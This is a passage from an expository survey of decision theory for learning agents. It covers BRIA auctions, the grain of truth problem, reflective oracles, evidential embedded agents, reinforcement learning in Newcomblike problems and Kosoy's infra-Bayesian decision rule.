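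- Coverage: if a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must test it by taking the option it recommends. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if its record, meaning the total reward in these tests minus the total promised, falls without limit.

To see how the conditions work together, suppose that in round t the agent can take either a known amount x or the value of the 2ᵗth binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. Assume the agent cannot predict these digits better than chance.

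1. One hypothesis always recommends the known amount and promises exactly x. It never breaks its promise, so the agent's estimate must be at least x in all but finitely many rounds.
2. Another always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. Its tests pay 0.5 on average, so its record rises, and the agent's estimate must eventually be at least 0.49. The same goes for 0.499 and so on.
3. The agent's estimate is therefore, in the limit, at least the larger of x and ½. Since it does not overestimate, it must also earn that much on average.
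4. The only way to do so is to choose the digit when x is below ½ and the known amount when x is above ½, with exceptions that become vanishingly rare.

The promises also protect the agent from unfair tests. Suppose each problem is to choose a number from a list, and the reward is the number chosen. If the agent compared hypotheses only by their average rewards, and happened to test "choose the largest" mostly on lists of small numbers, a worse rule could look better. If "choose the largest" promises the largest number on each list, its reward matches its promise whichever lists the agent tests it on.

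Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents exist by constructing one with an auction. In each round, every hypothesis bids the reward it promises or the balance of its account, whichever is smaller. The highest bidder determines the agent's choice, and its bid becomes the agent's estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance, for example 1/(t·i²) for hypothesis i in round t. The total allowance per round shrinks to zero, which prevents lasting overestimation. But each hypothesis's allowances add up without limit over time, so its balance will eventually cover another test.

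In the five-and-ten problem, a hypothesis that recommends $5 and promises 0.5 might win the early rounds. A hypothesis that recommends $10 and promises 1 collects allowances until it can bid slightly more than 0.5. It then wins, pays its bid and receives 1, so from then on it can afford to bid its full promise. A rich hypothesis can't keep the agent on $5 by betting that $10 is worthless, as Garrabrant's rich trader did, because it makes promises only about the option it recommends. To win while recommending $5, it would have to pay 1 and get back 0.5.

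The auction takes slightly more computing time than the hypotheses, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that some extra time is unavoidable. If the agent were as fast as the hypotheses it covers, one of them could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option, and promise a reward of 1, so the agent would never test that hypothesis.

They also prove that if some option yields at least L whenever the agent takes it, and a hypothesis can quickly identify that option and L, then the agent receives at least L on average in the long run. The agent therefore learns to take a₀ in the problem above and to take one box in Newcomb's problem. The proof for Newcomb's problem requires the million to be in the box whenever the agent takes one box, including when it does so as a test, so it does not apply to Garrabrant's predictor, which cannot foresee explorations.

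### When two such agents play each other

Suppose two BRIAs play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, each learning to maximise its reward in the current round only. Adding 1 to each payoff and dividing by 4 puts the payoffs between 0 and 1. Mutual cooperation then gives each agent 0.75 and mutual defection gives each 0.25, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0.

Each agent can guarantee itself 0.25 by defecting, so its long-run average reward is at least 0.25, as long as its hypotheses include the simplest ones. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem. For any pattern of joint play that gives both players more than their guarantee, there are two BRIAs whose long-run play comes arbitrarily close to that pattern. Mutual cooperation is one such pattern, so two BRIAs can end up nearly always cooperating, whereas learners that minimise regret always end up defecting.

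The proof schedules each agent's tests for rounds in which the opponent defects. For example, both agents could always estimate 0.7 and cooperate in 97% of rounds, which earns them at least 0.97 × 0.75 ≈ 0.73 on average. They use the remaining rounds to test hypotheses that promise more than 0.7. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 1 gets only 0.25 in each test, so its record falls and the agent may keep rejecting it.

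The tests are hardly representative. A hypothesis that recommends cooperating and promises a reward of 0.75 also fails, because its tests happen only when the opponent defects, although cooperation yields 0.75 in nearly all the remaining rounds. The two agents also have to coordinate their tests, which they do by randomising jointly. The theorem therefore shows that the criterion permits cooperation, but it gives no reason to expect cooperation between two BRIAs built separately by different people.

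### What happens in a single decision

Both criteria apply only in the long run. A BRIA would still meet both conditions if its first billion choices were replaced with arbitrary ones and all later choices and rewards stayed the same. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a similar result for logical inductors, which remain logical inductors after any change to their prices on finitely many days. Neither theory therefore gives a guarantee to an agent that meets an unfamiliar program once and must choose immediately, and the agent's price for "this program cooperates" could be anything.

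Oesterheld and colleagues accept this limit. They write that no theory could tell people in practice what odds to offer their colleagues on Goldbach's conjecture. They also write that a rational agent need not bet 50–50 on distant binary digits of π from the start, as long as it learns to. How long the learning takes is also unclear. Garrabrant and colleagues call their own convergence bounds poor, and *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory gives no useful estimate of the computation a reasoner needs for a given task, and no upper bound on what a reasoner with limited computation can do.

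The two theories may be closely related. Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that one could build a BRIA from a logical inductor that sometimes chooses pseudorandomly. They also ask whether a stronger version of their criterion would make an agent's estimates coherent, as a logical inductor's prices are in the limit. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) examines the limits of computable inductive logics in general.

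Critch posed the most relevant open problem for single decisions soon after the invention of logical induction. In *Abstract open problems in AI alignment, v.0.1*, he asks how an agent should manage its beliefs and decisions with exactly 1 GB of memory, a 1 GHz processor and 1 TB of disk space. The answer should come with provable guarantees, as logical induction does. It also can't use a larger computer to search for the best program for the small one, because the whole procedure has to fit on this hardware.

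## Agents that must model others as complex as themselves

Oesterheld and colleagues' auction agent has to be slightly slower than the hypotheses it tests. This is harmless if the environment is simpler than the agent. But when two such agents of equal speed meet, each agent's hypotheses may be too slow to predict the other. Bayesian learners have the same difficulty, which game theorists have studied since 1993 as the grain of truth problem.

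### The grain of truth problem

A Bayesian player in a repeated game starts with a class of strategies its opponent might be using and a prior probability for each. It updates these probabilities after every round and plays the best response to its current beliefs. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that such players learn to predict each other if each one's prior gives some positive probability, a "grain of truth", to the strategies the others actually use. Their play then comes arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing its strategy alone. A smaller positive probability slows the learning but doesn't prevent it.

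Classes of strategies that provide this grain of truth are hard to find. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each strategy in the class cooperates until a fixed round or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. The class also includes the strategy with no fixed round, which defects only after the opponent has. Whatever prior a player has over this class, its best response is to cooperate until the opponent looks too likely to defect, and then to defect forever. This strategy is also in the class, so two such players have a grain of truth, and they end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever. But if we add tit for tat to the class, the best response is no longer in it.

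Adding player 1's missing best response to the strategies player 2 considers doesn't help. Player 2's beliefs then change, and so does its own best response, which may now be missing from the strategies player 1 considers. Adding that one changes player 1's best response, and so on. Including every possible strategy also fails, because there are uncountably many and no prior can give each of them a positive probability.

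Hutter's AIXI is a clear example of this problem. Its hypotheses are all the environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and an environment gets prior weight 2⁻ᴷ if the shortest program for it has K bits. AIXI averages over these hypotheses and plans the actions with the highest expected total reward. The average is itself one of the hypotheses, so prediction alone does not cause the problem. Planning takes AIXI outside this class, because choosing the best action is harder to compute than any environment AIXI considers. If two AIXIs share a world, neither has that world among its hypotheses, so Kalai and Lehrer's theorem does not apply.

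An agent could instead use a single distribution to predict both its percepts (observations and rewards) and its own actions. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines such agents. Treating actions as predictable is not enough, because the agent still chooses them by planning rather than sampling them from that distribution.

### An oracle that may answer at random

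To escape the loop, a program must be able to predict programs of its own kind. A halting oracle does not make this possible, because it answers questions about ordinary programs but not about programs that consult a halting oracle. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) defines an oracle that can answer questions about programs that use the same oracle.

A query consists of a program M and a fraction p. M outputs 0 or 1, and it may toss coins and consult the oracle. The question is whether M outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. An oracle is reflective if it obeys three rules:

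- If the probability is above p, it answers yes.
- If the probability is below p, it answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer either way, and may choose at random.

If M sometimes runs forever, the probabilities of outputs 0 and 1 add up to less than 1. The oracle may then divide the missing probability between the two outputs in any way, as long as its answers to all queries about M are consistent.

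The last rule prevents paradoxes. For example, a liar program asks the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q were above ½, the oracle would always answer yes, making 1 − q equal to 0. If 1 − q were below ½, the oracle would always answer no, making 1 − q equal to 1. Both cases are contradictory, so q must be ½.

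Fallenstein and colleagues prove that one oracle can satisfy the rules for all programs at once. They begin with an arbitrary guess, which gives every query a probability of "yes" and every program a probability of outputting 1. They then define which guesses may follow it. To find a program's new probability, they run it for one step and look up the old guess for the state it reaches. If that step is a call to the oracle, the guessed probability of "yes" sets the weights of the two possible next states. A query's new probability is 1 if its program's guessed probability is above p, 0 if it is below p, and anything from 0 to 1 if they are equal. A guess that may follow itself is a reflective oracle, and a generalisation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that one exists.

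The theorem would not apply if the oracle always had to give a definite answer. The liar program can be graphed with its probability x of outputting 1 on the horizontal axis and the oracle's probability of answering "yes" on the vertical axis. The oracle's rules give a flat line at 0 up to x = ½ and a flat line at 1 after it. Letting the oracle randomise adds a vertical segment that joins them. The program's behaviour gives the sloping line 1 − x, which crosses this segment halfway up and would otherwise pass through the gap between the flat lines.

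### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, player 1 wins if the two choices match, and player 2 wins if they differ. If both players are deterministic programs that predict each other perfectly, no outcome is possible, because the loser would have foreseen the result and switched.

Fallenstein and colleagues give each player a reflective oracle and let it follow causal decision theory. A player can't work out its expected payoffs h for heads and t for tails by running the other player's program, because the two programs would run each other forever. Instead, the player writes a program that outputs 1 with probability (h − t + 1)/2, asks the oracle whether this probability is above ½, and plays heads if the answer is yes. The oracle's rules ensure that the player chooses the better side, and leave the choice open if the two sides are equally good.

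Let x be the probability that player 1 plays heads and y the probability that player 2 does. For player 1, h = y and t = 1 − y, so its query is about a program that outputs 1 with probability y. For player 2, h = 1 − x and t = x, so its query is about a program that outputs 1 with probability 1 − x.

1. Suppose y is above ½. Player 1 then always plays heads, so x = 1. Player 2's query concerns a probability of 0, so it always plays tails and y = 0, which is a contradiction.
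2. Suppose y is below ½. Then x = 0, player 2 always plays heads, and y = 1, which is also a contradiction.
3. So y = ½, and the same argument for x gives x = ½.

This is the game's only Nash equilibrium. All the randomness comes from the oracle's answers. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that in any game with finitely many players and two actions each, players of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that produces it. In a game with several equilibria, the players therefore coordinate on the same one only because they share an oracle. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they defect, even against a copy, as CDT agents do.

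### Learning who the opponents are

The players above know each other's programs. Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to solve the grain of truth problem for players who have to learn. Their class contains every environment that a program with coin tosses and a reflective oracle can generate. Two facts close the loop:

- The weighted average of all environments in the class is itself in the class.
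- For every environment in the class, a program with the oracle can follow an optimal policy. Such a program can estimate the values of two actions as precisely as it likes, but no estimate distinguishes an exact tie from a very small difference. A single query settles the choice, because in a tie any answer will do.

Bayesian agents of this kind therefore consider environments that contain other such agents possible. Unlike AIXI, they can model agents that are as powerful as they are.

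A grain of truth is still not enough if the players don't know which game they are playing. In an example from the 2016 paper, two Bayesian agents play matching pennies without knowing the rules or that there is an opponent. Player 1 repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and player 2 always plays heads, so player 1 wins two thirds of the rounds. Both could do better. Player 1, for example, could win every round by always playing heads. But each has a "dogmatic" prior under which departing from its current policy probably leads to a reward of 0 forever. Neither tests this belief, so they never find out that it is false.

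The remedy is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for it for a while, and then picks again. This makes the agent explore enough to learn. Leike and colleagues proved that if all the agents do this, the probability that a given agent's policy is within ε of the best response approaches 1 for any ε above zero. The result holds for every computable game with any finite number of players, including games that never repeat. It covers only situations that actually arise, because the agents don't learn how others would have reacted to moves nobody makes.

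Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) extended this work in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They proved what the 2016 paper had only suggested, that its class also satisfies Kalai and Lehrer's original conditions. In a known repeated game, ordinary Bayesian players with beliefs over all strategies computable with the oracle come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium without forced exploration, even if they don't know that the others are Bayesian. In matching pennies, players who care almost only about the current round end up choosing each side about half the time.

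Earlier theorems seemed to exclude such results. John Nachbar had shown that no class of strategies can meet a short list of natural conditions in games like matching pennies. One condition is that for every randomising strategy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic strategy that only takes actions the original takes with at least some fixed probability. Wyeth and colleagues' class violates this condition because it contains a strategy that, in round t, queries the oracle for what the t-th program on a list of all programs would do, and does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on the list, so in some round it takes an action that this strategy never takes.

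Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed that learning fails if a small random real number is added to each payoff. Rational players randomise only when two actions are exactly equally good, and a random change destroys any exact tie. Wyeth and colleagues avoid this problem because they require payoffs to be computable, and because the oracle can restore a tie by how it fills in the missing probabilities of programs that never halt. Their result therefore depends on payoffs not being changed by arbitrary real numbers.

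### Agents that predict their own actions

All these agents treat their own policy as something outside the world they are learning about. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) removes this separation. Its agent's hypotheses are "universes", each specifying both how the agent acts and how everything else responds. The agent updates its beliefs about universes after each of its own actions as well as after each percept.

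The agent evaluates its actions by evidential decision theory (EDT), so its own move can be evidence about other agents. Within any one universe, the players choose their moves in a round independently of each other. But if the agent gives some weight to universes in which its opponent runs the same policy, cooperating makes it more confident that the opponent is cooperating too.

Such a prior can also speed up learning. Suppose a policy has prior probability 1/1,000. If the agent treats its own policy and its opponent's as independent, the universe in which both follow this policy has prior probability 1/1,000,000. If the agent assigns a 50% chance to its opponent being a copy, that universe has prior probability of about 1/2,000. By a standard theorem, a Bayesian predictor's total expected error, measured in bits, is at most log₂(1/w), where w is the prior probability of the true universe.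 This bound is about 20 bits in the first case and 11 in the second. Meulemans and colleagues caution that these are only upper bounds, so the actual errors may differ by less.

Their example of cooperation is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical agents that care only about the current round. The agents don't know that they are identical. Each gives probability α to its opponent being a copy, and otherwise treats the opponent's policy as an independent draw from some distribution over deterministic policies. Suppose both have defected in every round so far, and let m be the probability that a policy drawn from this distribution would have done so. The record has probability m if the players are copies, because only one policy has to fit it, and m² if they are independent. By Bayes' rule, the probability that they are copies is now

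c = α / (α + (1 − α)m)

Given that the agent cooperates, its opponent is more likely to cooperate by exactly c than given that the agent defects. With the payoffs used so far, the opponent's cooperation is worth 3 and the agent's own costs 1, so the agent cooperates as soon as c is above 1/3. (Meulemans and colleagues use payoffs for which the threshold is 1/2.)

If α is above 1/3, the agents cooperate from the start. Otherwise they defect at first, but each round in which their moves match lowers m and raises c. Suppose policies with a fifth of the prior weight never stop defecting against a defector, so m falls towards 0.2. With α = 0.1, the agents switch to cooperation once m is below about 0.22, and then cooperate forever. With α = 0.05, they defect forever, because m would have to fall below about 0.11 for them to switch.

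The agent risks little by cooperating. If the opponent defects in that round, it can't be a copy of the agent, because a copy would have made the same move. In that case, the agent loses 1 and defects from then on.

### The equilibrium they reach

Meulemans and colleagues define a subjective embedded equilibrium to describe where such agents end up. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs, judged evidentially, and those beliefs correctly predict what happens. In the approximate version, the predictions may be off by up to ε.

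Their main convergence theorem covers infinitely repeated games in which the players know their own payoffs and see each other's moves. It assumes that each agent's prior contains a grain of truth about the whole universe, including the agent itself, and gives every possible history a positive probability. Then, for every ε above zero, there is a time after which the agents stay in an approximate equilibrium with probability above 1 − ε. If each agent's prior treats its own policy as independent of the others' policies, the theorem reduces to Kalai and Lehrer's, and the agents approach an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

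Mutual cooperation in a single game between copies is a subjective embedded equilibrium. The proof defines the expected payoff of defecting as a limit, because an EDT agent that knows its own choice has no defined expected payoff for the other action. Meulemans and colleagues let the agent believe that both players cooperate with probability 1 − δ and both defect with probability δ, then shrink δ to zero. For every positive δ, defecting implies that the opponent also defects, so the agent expects 0 from defecting and 2 from cooperating.

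The answer changes if the limit is taken with the small probability δ on the case in which the agent defects and the opponent cooperates. The agent then expects 3 from defecting, so cooperation is no longer the best response. Both sets of beliefs fit the observed cooperation equally well. For this reason, Meulemans and colleagues also define an embedded equilibrium, in which all players evaluate untaken actions with one commonly known distribution over possible universes. This distribution might reflect genetic kinship or a designer's decision to make the players identical. The theory assumes the distribution, much as functional decision theory assumes its logical graph.

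### What the cooperation depends on

The convergence theorem does not favour cooperation, since permanent defection is also a subjective embedded equilibrium. In the example, cooperation depends on the evidential rule and the prior. A CDT agent would defect at any α. Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential rule partly because it allows new ways to reach cooperation, and partly because current AI prediction models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily support interventions. The first reason depends on cooperation being desirable, so the result isn't an independent argument for the rule.

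They defend the prior on grounds of simplicity. Describing two copies takes about half as many bits as describing two different agents of similar complexity, so a prior that favours short descriptions favours copies. They prove that under a universal prior of this kind, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. But this may be less information than cooperation requires. In the example, lowering α from 0.1 to 0.05 turns permanent cooperation into permanent defection.

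The example uses a small class of policies for which one can check the grain of truth directly. For the general case, Meulemans and colleagues extend reflective oracles to a class of universes that contain the agent. This class includes every computable universe. They also construct an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, which is a predictor whose hypotheses include programs that use the predictor itself.

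### What a real computer would lose

No program can compute a reflective oracle. If one could, the liar program could compute the oracle's probability of answering yes, instead of querying it, and do the opposite of the more likely answer. The liar program would then be deterministic, so the oracle would have to predict its output with certainty, and the prediction would be wrong.

Leike and colleagues proved that some reflective oracles are nevertheless limit-computable, which means that a program can produce a series of guesses that converges to the right answer. Their program lists all queries. At stage k, it guesses the answers to the first k queries to a precision of 2⁻ᵏ, then runs the programs those queries concern for k steps to check whether the guesses violate the rules. If no extension of its earlier guesses passes the check, it revises them. It revises the guesses from each stage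 only finitely many times, so they converge.

With such an oracle, the agents that use Thompson sampling are limit-computable too, and Wyeth and colleagues state their main result for unknown games in this form. But an agent that has to move must stop the calculation at some point, and it can't tell whether its current guess is close to the final one. The theorem applies only to the policy at the end of this infinite calculation, so it guarantees nothing for an agent that stops early. Even for the final policy, it doesn't establish how many rounds the agents need to approach equilibrium.

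Separately built agents face a further problem, because there are many reflective oracles and the theorems require all players to use the same one. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify. They consider it more plausible for a single agent that predicts itself, and speculate that it might also hold for members of a common culture or parts of one mind.

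## Learning with guarantees when the environment predicts the learner

Reflective oracles let an agent exactly model a world that contains agents as capable as itself, but no computer can run such an oracle. Reinforcement learning runs on ordinary computers and needs no model of the other agents. In its simplest form, the learner estimates the reward from each action, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, occasionally tries the others, and updates its estimates as rewards come in. This works well if the environment responds only to the learner's actions, but it can fail if the environment also responds to what is known about the learner.

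*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that experiments by picking a careful or an aggressive style at random each morning, without other drivers being able to tell which. Careful driving will probably do better, because the accidents it avoids matter more than the longer journeys. But if a whole fleet then always drives carefully, other drivers learn this and cut the cars off, which makes journeys much longer than in the experiment and removes some of the safety benefit.

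### What ordinary reinforcement learning converges to

Bell and colleagues model such cases as Newcomblike decision processes, in which rewards and later states depend on the learner's policy as well as on the action it takes. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability p with which the learner takes one box, and fills the opaque box with that probability. The full box is worth 10 and the transparent box 5. The expected rewards are:

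- taking one box: 10p
- taking both boxes: 10p + 5
- following the whole policy: p·10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

The best policy is to take one box every time, which earns 10. But the learner compares actions rather than policies, and at every value of p, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one. As the learner shifts towards taking both, p falls, and it ends up earning 5. Garrabrant's exploring agent made the same mistake when it learned to take $10 and lost a larger reward.

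The general theorem covers learners that in the long run take only the actions with the highest estimated value, and whose estimates become accurate if their policy converges. If such a learner's policy converges, the limit is ratifiable, a term from philosophy meaning that every action the policy takes is the best one available, given that the agent follows that policy. In Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes is ratifiable. A learner that stops exploring early can keep taking one box, but only because it never finds out what the second box would add.

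A ratifiable policy always exists if rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy, but the learner may never reach one. In Death in Damascus, a problem by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, the agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death goes wherever he predicts the agent will be. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability one half. A learner that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimated value never chooses the two cities with equal probability, so it cannot converge.

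Learners that turn their estimates smoothly into probabilities do better. In a version where meeting Death in Aleppo is only half as bad, they reliably found the best mixture, which chooses Aleppo with probability two thirds, if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions in which learners of this kind almost surely never settle. Simulations suggest the same happens in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies the learner's probabilities, when the penalty for losing is ten times the reward for winning.

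Bell and colleagues note that estimating the value of whole policies instead of single actions would avoid the problem in principle, but that it is not yet clear how practical this is.

### A set of distributions in place of one prior

On the podcast AXRP (2021), the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy discussed a different approach, infra-Bayesianism, which she developed with Alex Appel. It modifies Bayesian decision theory to handle cases where the true environment is not among those the agent can consider, or where the environment can simulate what the agent will do. These cases often occur together, because an environment that contains a simulator of the agent is usually too complex for the agent to model exactly.

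An infra-Bayesian hypothesis describes only part of the environment. Suppose every even-numbered bit of a signal comes from a fair coin, and an unknown program chooses the odd-numbered bits. A Bayesian needs a probability for every possible sequence, including the bits the program chooses. An infra-Bayesian agent can instead use a credal set, which is a closed, convex set of probability distributions. Here it contains every distribution under which the even bits are fair coin tosses, whatever the odd bits are. The agent therefore needs no probabilities for the odd bits, a situation economists call Knightian uncertainty. It picks the policy whose lowest expected payoff over the set is highest.

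Sets of distributions and worst-case choice are much older than infra-Bayesianism. Kosoy describes infra-Bayesianism's contribution as combining them with reinforcement learning theory, which studies how fast an agent learns over many successive decisions, and applying the result to problems like Newcomb's.

Decisions in a row require a rule for updating, and the obvious rule fails. Suppose the set contains two distributions, A and B, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. A gives some event E a probability of 50% and an expected payoff of 0.2 if E does not happen. B gives E a probability of 1% and an expected payoff of 0.9 otherwise. If the agent's plan for E is worth v under A and w under B, the whole policy is worth

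- under A: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5v = 0.1 + 0.5v
- under B: 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01w = 0.891 + 0.01w

A is the worst case whatever the plan, so the agent should choose its plan for E by A. Suppose E then happens. If the agent drops the other branch and compares only 0.5v with 0.01w, B almost always becomes the worst case, even though B made E very unlikely. Infra-Bayesian updating therefore keeps the constants 0.1 and 0.891, which are what the branch that did not happen contributed to the expected value under A and B. The agent then still wants to follow its plan. Keeping these constants also makes it behave like an updateless agent, which is why it pays in counterfactual mugging.

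### Newcomb's problem without wrong predictions

Worst-case reasoning alone gives the wrong answer in Newcomb's problem. If the agent treats the content of the opaque box as simply unknown, the worst case is $0 for taking only that box and $1,000 for taking both, so it takes both.

Kosoy and Appel's remedy, which they call the Nirvana trick, is to let the hypothesis contain every possible prediction and to give the agent an infinite payoff whenever it does something other than what was predicted.

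| | Predicted one box | Predicted both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Take one box** | $1,000,000 | ∞ | $1,000,000 |
| **Take both** | ∞ | $1,000 | $1,000 |

An infinitely good outcome is never the worst case, so wrong predictions do not affect the calculation and the agent takes one box. It does not need to work out what the predictor would have done if the agent's program had returned something else.

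Later versions of the theory get the same result without infinities. They replace payoffs with losses between 0 and 1, and let the probabilities in a hypothesis add up to less than 1. When an action contradicts the prediction, that branch ends and its probability drops out of the total, so it adds nothing to the loss.

In Newcomb's problem, this rule is equivalent to EDT for an agent that is certain the prediction is correct. The two rules differ in counterfactual mugging, where an EDT agent refuses to pay.

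### One format for four rules

Kosoy wrote this rule and the older ones in the same format to compare them. A problem has a set of possible outcomes, a set of policies, and a loss L for each outcome. Each policy π also has a set C(π) of outcomes consistent with the agent following π. For example, an outcome in which the agent never sees a full box is consistent with every policy for what to do with a full box.

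- **FDT** needs a distribution P(π) over C(π) for every policy, which represents the logical counterfactual "the agent follows π". The agent picks the policy with the lowest expected loss.
- **CDT** has the same form, but the distributions represent causal counterfactuals. Any two policies must give the same probability to every outcome consistent with both.
- **EDT** needs a tree of decision points and one distribution that also covers the agent's own behaviour. At each point, the agent conditions on having reached it and on following a given policy from there.
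- **Disambiguative Decision Theory**, Kosoy's name for the infra-Bayesian rule, needs only a set Θ of distributions over outcomes, whose probabilities may add up to less than 1. The agent picks the policy π that minimises

max over P in Θ of Σ P(ω)·L(ω), summed over the outcomes ω in C(π)

The name refers to the last step. The belief Θ leaves the agent's own policy ambiguous, and restricting the sum to C(π) removes the ambiguity.

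Any problem stated for FDT can be translated into Kosoy's format if Θ contains the distributions P(π) for all policies and their mixtures. The agent then checks each policy π against every policy the predictor might have expected, and counts only the outcomes that π does not contradict. Kosoy uses FDT as her standard of comparison, although she thinks nobody has rigorously defined its logical counterfactuals. Her rule requires less, because an agent can learn a set like Θ from experience.

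Two conditions determine how far the rules agree. A problem is pseudocausal if the outcome can't depend on what the agent would do in situations of probability zero. More exactly, if everything that can happen under policy π is also consistent with policy π′, then π and π′ must produce the same distribution over outcomes. A problem is stable if it has an FDT-optimal policy π* such that every policy whose possible outcomes are all consistent with π* is also optimal. Every pseudocausal problem is stable, but some stable problems are not pseudocausal.

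Kosoy proved that for every stable problem, her rule and FDT agree if the agent faces the problem enough times in a row.

### Blackmail by letter

The extortion letter that defeats EDT is called XOR blackmail because its sender writes only if exactly one of two things is true. In the usual version, a house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cost the owner $1,000,000. The sender asks for $1,000, and writes only if there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there are termites and the owner will refuse.

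With losses in millions of dollars, the calculation is:

| Policy the blackmailer expects | What happens | Loss counted if the owner's policy is to pay | Loss counted if it is to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 99%: letter, no termites, owner pays (0.001). 1%: termites, no letter (1) | 0.01099 | 0.01 |
| Refuse | 99%: no letter, no termites (0). 1%: letter, termites, owner refuses (1) | 0 | 0.01 |
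| **Worst case** | | **0.01099** | **0.01** |

The owner refuses to pay, as under FDT. Paying does nothing about the termites and adds $1,000 to the worst-case loss. The refuser's loss in the top row excludes the 99% in which the owner gets the letter and pays, because that outcome contradicts refusing.

### Transparent boxes

When the agent can see into both boxes, the details of the prediction matter. Suppose first that the predictor leaves the large box empty if and only if it expects the agent to take both boxes on seeing it empty. Assume also that the agent takes both boxes if the large one is full. The best policy is then to take only the large box if it is empty, because an agent with this policy always finds it full and gets $1,001,000. The problem is not pseudocausal, since the outcome depends on what the agent would do in a situation that never arises. But it is stable, and Kosoy's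 rule picks the best policy in a single round. EDT gives no answer, because it would have to condition on an event of probability zero.

In the more familiar version, the prediction is about what the agent would do on seeing the box full. Suppose an agent with the right policy considers the hypothesis that the predictor expects it to take both boxes. Under that hypothesis the box is empty, so the agent never gets to show that the prediction is wrong. The hypothesis therefore remains the worst case, and the agent expects $1,000 whatever its policy for full boxes. As a result, Kosoy's rule ranks the best and worst policies equally, even when the problem is repeated, and in some variants it ranks the wrong policy higher. Similarly, in Parfit's hitchhiker with a driver who is never wrong, the rule gives the agent no reason to pay.

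A little noise changes this. Let the predictor fill the box with probability ε even when it expects the agent to take both. If losses run from 0 for $1,001,000 to 1 for nothing, an empty box costs the agent about 0.999 and a full box taken alone costs 0.001. With ε = 0.1, the worst-case average losses are:

| Rounds | Take only the full box | Take both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
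| 10 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.90 |

In a single round the agent is still indifferent. But each time the predictor wrongly expects it to take both boxes, there is a 10% chance that the box is full anyway, and the agent's choice then contradicts the prediction. The hypothesis that the predictor is wrong in every round keeps only 0.9ⁿ of its probability after n rounds. The agent needs more rounds when ε is smaller, and if ε = 0, no number of rounds is enough.

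Kosoy argues that pseudocausality is a natural condition because no real agent is certain which problem it faces. If an agent sees something it had given probability zero, it should conclude that it faces a different problem.

The same method leads an agent to cooperate in a game against itself. A predictor tosses a coin and shows the agent the result. The agent then plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against the move it would have made if the coin had landed the other way. CDT recommends defection, as it does against a copy. Under Kosoy's rule, with a loss of (3 − payoff)/4, the worst-case loss in one round is 0.5 for always cooperating, 0.75 for always defecting, and 0.5 for cooperating on only one side of the coin. Over two rounds, the worst-case loss for always cooperating falls to about 0.31 and the other two don't change, so the agent cooperates.

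### Adding a constant

Adding the same number to every loss makes no difference under the other three rules, but it can under Kosoy's rule, because a contradiction always counts as zero. In one round of the noisy problem with ε = 0.1, both policies score 0.90. If we add 1 to every loss, taking only the full box scores 0.9 × 1.999 = 1.80, while taking both boxes scores 1.90. The agent now has a clear preference solely because of the added constant.

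As the added constant grows, the rule approaches an idealised version that no longer depends on constants. In stable problems, every policy this version selects is also optimal under FDT, even in a single round. Kosoy thinks this apparent improvement is incompatible with learning, because a tiny change in a probability can change its recommendation abruptly. She suspects that learning makes the dependence on constants unavoidable, but says she is not ready to explain why.

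### How fast a robust learner can learn

These calculations assume that the agent already has the right set of distributions. A learner starts with many hypotheses and has to find out which is true. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, proved how fast a learner can do this. In each of T rounds, the learner picks an action, sees an outcome, and gets a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis assigns a credal set of outcome distributions to each action. The environment may pick any distribution from the true hypothesis's set, based on everything that has happened so far. An "action" can also be a whole policy for an episode of many steps, so a hypothesis can describe an environment that responds to the policy.

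If V is the best worst-case reward per round that an agent could guarantee itself by knowing the true hypothesis, the learner's regret is

regret = T·V − (its expected total reward)

The more common standard compares the learner with the best action in hindsight. It is unworkable in these environments because regret can grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

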